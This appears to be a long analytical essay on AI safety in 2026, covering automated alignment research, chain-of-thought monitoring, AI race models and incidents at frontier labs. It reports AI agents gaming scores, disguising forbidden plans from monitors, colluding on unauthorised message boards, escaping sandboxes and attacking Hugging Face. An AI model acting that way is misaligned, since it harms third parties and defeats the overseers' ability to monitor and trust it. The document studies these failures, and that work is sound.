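By 2026 AI agents were doing some of this research. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* an experiment at Anthropic in which agents tried to improve how a weak model trains a strong one. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chatbot replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

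The score is impressive but hard to interpret, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is stronger evidence that the agents had found a real improvement. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was within the noise.

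The agents also cheated. On the mathematics questions, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks.

The researchers needed far less time to check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, and the strategy of asking the machine depends on that difference. But Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single score to aim for. It also warns that later methods could become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

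*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved closer to practical alignment. It covered ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and it failed if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents' top method reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

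Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore say that this isn't a direct comparison. It mainly shows that agents can produce and test promising ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the people received.

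In a smaller trial, a weaker model helped train a stronger one, as the plan of small steps requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise the audit score. Of these experiments, this trial came closest to a real handover, but it covered only one small step and ten known faults.

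Chen and colleagues acknowledge several risks as the steps get harder. Agents can't train out a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Some faults may appear only after days of independent work, which would slow experiments, so alignment could fall behind capability even while it improved. A monitoring program also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a winning method. The true number could be higher, since these are only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

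### Reading the machine's reasoning

The monitor caught those agents partly by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. One agent had written that resubmitting was "just a lottery". Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer can work out what it is really doing from its reasoning and actions. Reading a model's reasoning gives people another way to judge advice they can't check directly, but this method may not last. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile".

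OpenAI's own tests soon gave that warning some support. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published alongside the model in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, researchers slipped a hint into a question, and a second model had to work out from Astra's reasoning whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. In others, the second model looked for signs of cheating on programming tasks. It did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

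The main cause was that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, which leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when it wrote more, but didn't always close. In one test, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's medical answers, but its reasoning gave apparently independent grounds for them. Its final answers did acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's. Monitors given only Astra's actions and answers did somewhat better than before, while those given everything generally did worse.

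OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both findings may well be right, but the first makes the second harder to confirm, because a model can receive fewer flags either by behaving better or by revealing less. OpenAI says the results make it important to develop ways to audit alignment that don't depend on written reasoning.

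The decline could go further. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their work through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read the reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

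## Why the first machine might come from a careless developer

Kokotajlo's worry about what others might do applies to every safeguard. A company could test its models thoroughly, confine them and keep their reasoning readable, and a rival that did none of this could still build an ultraintelligent machine first. Good expressed a similar worry about international competition in 1998, though he didn't explain how competition would lead to disaster.

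### What makes a developer careless

A developer might release a dangerous machine through ignorance, honest error, negligence, recklessness or malice. An ignorant developer doesn't know about the danger. One who makes an honest error takes proper care but still reaches the wrong conclusion. A negligent developer omits precautions that a sensible person would take, often without thinking about them. A reckless developer knows the risk is serious and takes it without good reason, while a malicious developer intends the harm.

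A careless developer takes less care than the danger warrants but does not intend harm. Carelessness therefore includes ignorance, negligence and recklessness, but not malice or honest error. The level of care warranted has to depend on what the developer could have known at the time, because otherwise every failure would count as carelessness.

A company can be reckless in releasing a model even after testing it for a year with the best methods available. Suppose the tests miss a fault because the model has learned to behave well whenever it detects a test. If the company knew that its tests had this weakness and that the model could cause a catastrophe, it should have known that the tests weren't enough to justify the release.

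Another company cancels the last two months of testing to release its model before a rival does. If its managers never considered what the tests might find, they were negligent. If they knew the tests might reveal a serious fault, they were reckless, unless the hurry was justified. They would probably justify it by saying the rival was even less careful, but every developer in a race can say this about the others, and not all of them can be right.

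A third developer thinks the danger is imaginary and runs only the tests needed to make the product work. If its leaders have never looked at the arguments, their ignorance is hard to excuse by late 2026. If they have studied the arguments and remain unconvinced, they may be making an honest mistake, but they still take too little care. It seems best to call them careless without necessarily blaming them, since their machine is as dangerous as a reckless developer's.

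Different causes of carelessness may need different remedies. A large fine could deter a reckless developer, who already knows about the risk. It would hardly deter one who is sure that the accident will never happen, but better evidence might change that developer's mind.

### The argument from the race

The argument that a careless developer might come first runs:

1. Several developers could build the machine.
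2. Some of them take more care than others.
3. Care takes time.
4. Whoever finishes first determines what happens to everyone.
5. The race therefore favours a less careful developer, and everyone has to live with the result.

Cade's 1966 book makes a similar argument about nations instead of companies. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Cade predicted that any major nation led by a "superior, unemotional intelligence" would soon dominate the world, so someone would eventually build one. The other major nations would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that had already done so. Cade expected this to end in a single world dictatorship.

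In Cade's version, a nation that restricts what its machine knows loses power rather than time. Each nation also knows it is giving up control, and does so because the alternative looks worse.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) briefly presents the version about speed, warning that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win an arms race. It credits the idea to a 2009 conference paper by Carl Shulman. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

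Being careful doesn't always slow a developer down overall. A model that reliably follows instructions sells better, and faults are cheaper to repair when engineers find them early. A race mainly pushes developers to skip precautions that cost more than they earn, such as a long delay to look for a fault that customers would never notice.

Even when care takes extra time, the careless developer may lose. If two developers are equally capable, care adds six months to one project, and luck makes each finishing date vary with a standard deviation of a year, the careless developer finishes first about 64 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of three months, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The advantage of carelessness depends on how much time it saves compared with everything else that affects who finishes first.

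The fourth premise is doubtful if Hanson is right that improvements will spread among many firms, because then perhaps no single machine would determine everyone's future. But a careless developer who came fifth could still release a machine that nobody could control, unless the machines already in use could contain it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the machine first. The machine succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

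A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The importance of capability relative to risk-taking is μ. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as having the largest possible lead in capability over another team.

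Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, all the teams choose the same s. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

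s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one in two.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1, so more capable teams take more care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. When the leader's safety is s, the second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s is Δ/e, so at that level the second team has no reason to cut further.

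The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues are right that lowering enmity or raising μ never makes a disaster more likely in the model. Their other conclusions have exceptions.

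More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams will "certainly" make things worse if capability matters little. But under their own formula, an extra team can reduce the risk when enmity (e) is below one-seventh. With e at 0.1 and the importance of capability (μ) at 1, a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent. They recognise that extra teams can help when capability matters a lot. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

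Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But at an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more the teams know about their own and one another's capabilities, though the body of the paper acknowledges that such exceptions can happen.

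All the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk, and the most capable one wins whenever the teams know at least their own capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is also the team that takes the most care, so the model doesn't show that the least careful team wins. The danger arises because rivalry makes all the teams take less care than they otherwise would. A race could therefore be dangerous even if the second premise were false and every developer began equally cautious.

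### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and never react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

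If the hazard is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is high, they hold back, and in between they might do either. Racing is still dangerous when the hazard is low, because the firms keep running the risk. Holding back is also harder if firms can hide their newest systems, since one could build a large lead before its rival responded.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists study firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends that way. At intermediate levels of trust, finding out faster can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may wait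 for the rival to stop first.

Knowing about rivals is therefore dangerous in one model and often helpful in the others. The main reason seems to be that firms can gain from restraint when they can respond to each other.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more of the industry's resources go to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

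Suppose that AGI carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm 100, and that the winner gains 20 if there is no catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 40 by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if rivals will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 50. If the firm joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose 47.5, assuming that its entry doesn't increase the risk. Joining is therefore slightly better for the firm, even though every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

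Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the loss from racing. In his model, three companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. They race because each company's speed improves its own odds of winning, and it counts only its own share of the extra danger. Under a common limit on research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6 per cent.

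The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the competition until the companies in his calculation choose to race that fast. His results show how much a race could matter if the scenario were right, but they aren't estimates of the real risk.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid at least twice as much. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, or each player received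 50 if they tied, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Even at the highest risk, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, they tied and got 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe won outright, with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

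The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, which are weaker evidence because they weren't specified in advance. People tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. When two players were level, one who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

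The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, which fits the race argument, but the rules made that almost inevitable.

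In this experiment, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. People might take more care if their choices endangered others, or less if others bore most of the harm. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had language models play it. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they make poor substitutes for human developers in such experiments.

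### One mistaken optimist is enough

A dangerous machine could come first even if nobody were racing or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each member judges the action's value independently, with random error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one member overestimates its value enough to go ahead. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few would do little harm, and they spread until they were destroying farmland.

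If each of N developers wrongly judges an unsafe machine safe with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1, the chance that at least one developer is wrong is 41 per cent for five developers and 65 per cent for ten. Those who judge correctly hold back, so the first machine comes from a developer who was wrong. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

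The formula assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. In practice, the developers may use the same tests, read the same research and train similar models. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a common flaw misleads all of them, and independent mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error back to 10 per cent. In the extreme case, the developers share all their mistakes.

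| Chance that | Independent mistakes | Partly shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five is wrong | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| At least one of ten is wrong | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| Most of five are wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

When developers share the same mistakes, it is less likely that one of them wrongly goes ahead, but voting, the obvious remedy, is also less effective. A majority of five is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but if all their mistakes are shared, a vote is no better than one developer's opinion, and none of them will notice the error and warn the others.

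Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting, sharing evidence, or deferring to a law or institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until a conference the following February. People who can't communicate can instead demand stronger evidence before they act. In an example where the typical error has size 1, someone deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above 0. With two people who could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above about 1. So the more developers could build the machine, the surer each should be before going ahead, but a race pushes them to go ahead when they are less sure.

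However, people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues mainly from this record. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential, so some extra boldness did them good. The historical record is also a poor guide to mistakes that nobody would survive.

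### Whether self-interest, cost or customers would prevent it

Developers, like everyone else, would suffer in a catastrophe, so they have a selfish reason to take care. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people assume, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

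*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If this means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth at most 0.85 to a country that values a safe victory at 1. If two equal rivals both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2, where W is the loss from coming second. So neither has a reason to break the pause if W is below 0.3. But if W is 1, pausing is worth only 0.5, and racing against a rival who pauses could be worth much more.

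Self-interest isn't enough to rule out a race. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues already assume that a disaster hurts every developer, and the developers race anyway. Self-interest also restrains developers only as far as they believe the risk is real. If the true risk is 15 per cent but one developer thinks it is 1 per cent, that developer will see little danger in racing. The self-interest objection therefore applies best to reckless developers and hardly at all to those who think the danger is imaginary.

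The cost of chips and data centres restricts the race to a few rich companies and states. This helps, but perhaps less than people hope. If three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudgement, there is still a 27 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams are enough for a dangerous race. Being rich enough to compete also doesn't make a developer careful. And the costs fall over time, since the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, training a model of a given ability takes about a ninth as much computing power two years later.

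Customers and courts may punish carelessness, and early race models by game theorists included this possibility. In *To regulate or not* (2019), skipping precautions makes developers faster and saves them money, but they bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and refuse to buy. Suppose two developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and one becomes 50 per cent faster by skipping precautions. Its share rises from a half to three-fifths. If its chance of exposure in each round is more than one in six, it loses more sales than it gains on average, ignoring the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first.

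That protection works for faults that customers can see. A company that uses its most powerful model only for its own research has no customers to reassure. Liability fails for the worst accidents because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay only $10 billion. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Fear of ordinary lawsuits might still encourage careful habits that also make large accidents less likely.

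### How much time a lead buys

A developer far enough ahead could pause to make its machine safe and still finish first. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this when all the teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader's level of safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 suggest that leads are short. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. If complete safety took six months, a seven-week lead would be about 0.27 in the model's units. With an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.27 and have a 73 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.25, it could be completely safe. It could also be completely safe with an enmity of 1 if the safety work took only seven weeks. Nobody knows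 how long that work would take for a superintelligence, but a single large training run can take three months.

How long a developer stays in first place doesn't quite show how far ahead it is. A developer might lose first place after seven weeks and regain it with a model that was already almost finished. Published scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the developer with the top score could be further ahead than it appears, or in second place without knowing it.

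An intelligence explosion could make a short lead more valuable. If the leader's research ran ten times faster, it would make as much progress in seven weeks as it now makes in about 16 months. But human testers wouldn't work faster, and a rival that reached the same stage seven weeks later would speed up too. The leader could use its advantage for safety only if machines did much of the safety work and people could trust the results.

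The four-month gap matters most if the leading developers agree to stop together. If open models kept improving at the same pace, they would reach the leaders' level about four months into the pause, and any developer with enough computers could continue from there. Open models might improve more slowly, though, because their makers learn partly from what the leaders publish and release, and a pause would give them less to learn from.

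## How carefully frontier developers have acted

A lead of a few weeks or months makes a safe outcome more likely only if the developer who has it will spend some of that time on safety. Any company can promise to do that, so the past conduct of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI of the day, is a better guide, especially when being careful put them at a disadvantage.

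A careful developer takes precautions before the danger appears, as a factory owner does by installing sprinklers before a fire. The developer also keeps its precautions when they become burdensome, because a promise to stop at some level of danger means little until the developer reaches that level. It lets independent reviewers check its work. When a precaution fails, it quickly tells the people affected and the public.

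An accident alone doesn't prove carelessness, and a company that reports its accidents may look worse than one that kept quiet about its own or never noticed them.

### The researchers who thought 1972 was too early

Researchers listed many of today's worries long before any machine gave them reason to act. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research or the computer industry, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, who had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, organised the meeting and put Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine on the reading list.

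The group feared that people would lose control of systems too complex to understand and lose freedom by handing decisions to machines. It also listed "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence", 26 years before Good blamed competition in his biography. Yet in the statement they all signed, they called for no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought it "too early to speculate". He also expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, which resembles Good's plan of asking the machine.

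Powell argues that the claim of "too early" was disingenuous, because the group speculated freely. Michie gave them a questionnaire on when machines would match adult humans and whether there was a significant risk of a takeover. Powell thinks they put off action partly because they expected their own research to provide the answers and partly because they feared for their funding. Michie first called the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker* and planned to discuss only threats. By the time it took place, a government review had threatened his budget, "responsibility" in the title had become "implications", and the agenda included benefits.

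The evidence about funding is circumstantial, and the researchers had a better excuse for waiting than anyone has now. No machine in 1972 could have escaped human control, and researchers later largely abandoned the methods the group had in mind, so detailed safeguards might have been useless. But the group could have taken some cheap steps. Later that year Michie recommended auditing computer programs and asked for £4,000 to study the subject for two years. The other members showed little interest, and he tried and failed to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

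Michie's reading list also included a paper by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who complained that the typical essay on computers told the public to rely on computer scientists for protection. When Weizenbaum attacked the field in a 1976 book, Michie accused him of "demagogy". They disagreed largely about whether science was a force for good, but Weizenbaum's complaint is also a good argument for outside checks. Most of the people who decided in 1972 that action could wait did work that any action would have restricted.

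### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could yet make such a group very hard to shut down, but it expected this to change substantially within months.

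OpenAI therefore had a warning from outside, as well as others from its own systems. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later investigated what happened that summer. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June agents gained full administrative access to one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop.

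These evaluations measured hacking ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, and told each to break into a test program in one particular way. The test's designers estimated that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead, and on 8 July one of them started a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

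On 11 July their efforts turned into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could fool the scoring program. Most of the agents OpenAI had launched never found the board, but over 90 per cent of those active on it during the attack quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task, and at least one agent refused to take part.

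Some of OpenAI's choices were defensible. It had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the other model, which OpenAI had built for internal research and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. A model like that ought to be tested. But a careful developer would have made sure that the copies were isolated before setting thousands of them to work on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible.

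OpenAI has admitted that it missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its staff were negligent if they overlooked the signs, and probably reckless if they understood them and carried on. In either case, an evaluation meant to measure a danger put another company at risk.

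One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack should be robust and independent of one another, as security engineers have taught for decades.

### Who found out, and when

According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its full effects. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It is also the most worrying one, because a developer can't stop or correct agents when it doesn't know what they are doing. The latest entries that OpenAI recovered from the message board date from 19 July, three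 days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Once OpenAI knew of the failure, it was fairly open about it, disclosing more and sooner than most companies do. It described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report three weeks later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators published their own 91-page report the same day.

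Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests. Either Anthropic knew for most of that time and was slow to tell people, or it had the same difficulty as OpenAI in noticing what its agents did.

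METR documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. OpenAI spent the months after July reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was right to search its old records for victims after such a failure, but the number it found suggests that it had been a poor judge of what its agents were doing. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how long each organisation waited to be told.

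The public depends heavily on the companies for this kind of information. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use new systems internally first, and that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies must report. A developer that quietly fixed a minor escape by one of its systems might never have to report it.

### Pauses and withheld models

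Developers also did some expensive things for the sake of safety in 2026. The clearest examples are these:

| Act of caution | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations | April | The model's ability to find security flaws |
| OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, some riskier training | August | Breaches by its own models |
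| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | September | A model that reached the internet |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Internal safety tests |

Three of the five acts followed a breach by the same company's models. The developer took the other two because of what it had learned about the model itself, and those two are stronger evidence of care.

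Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the best example of a developer acting carefully. Anthropic could have sold the model widely, but in early April it restricted access because criminals could have used it to find weaknesses in other people's software, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. Restricting access protects people from the model's users, but it does nothing to stop the model from escaping its developer.

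OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up the release without waiting for the model to cause an accident. This was the right decision, though less impressive than it would have been in June. By the time OpenAI made it, the company had had two serious incidents in three months and would have found it hard to explain releasing a third source of trouble.

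The August pauses look more like attempts to fix existing problems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing its breaches.

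OpenAI's repairs did not stop one of its research models from using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on about 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run began. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, so that it could find the weak points first. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had escaped, moved between its systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated.

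OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take some effort, which a more capable model might find easy. Still, attacking its own defences before restarting was a real precaution, and OpenAI published unflattering results. It did not publish them until 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to object before training resumed.

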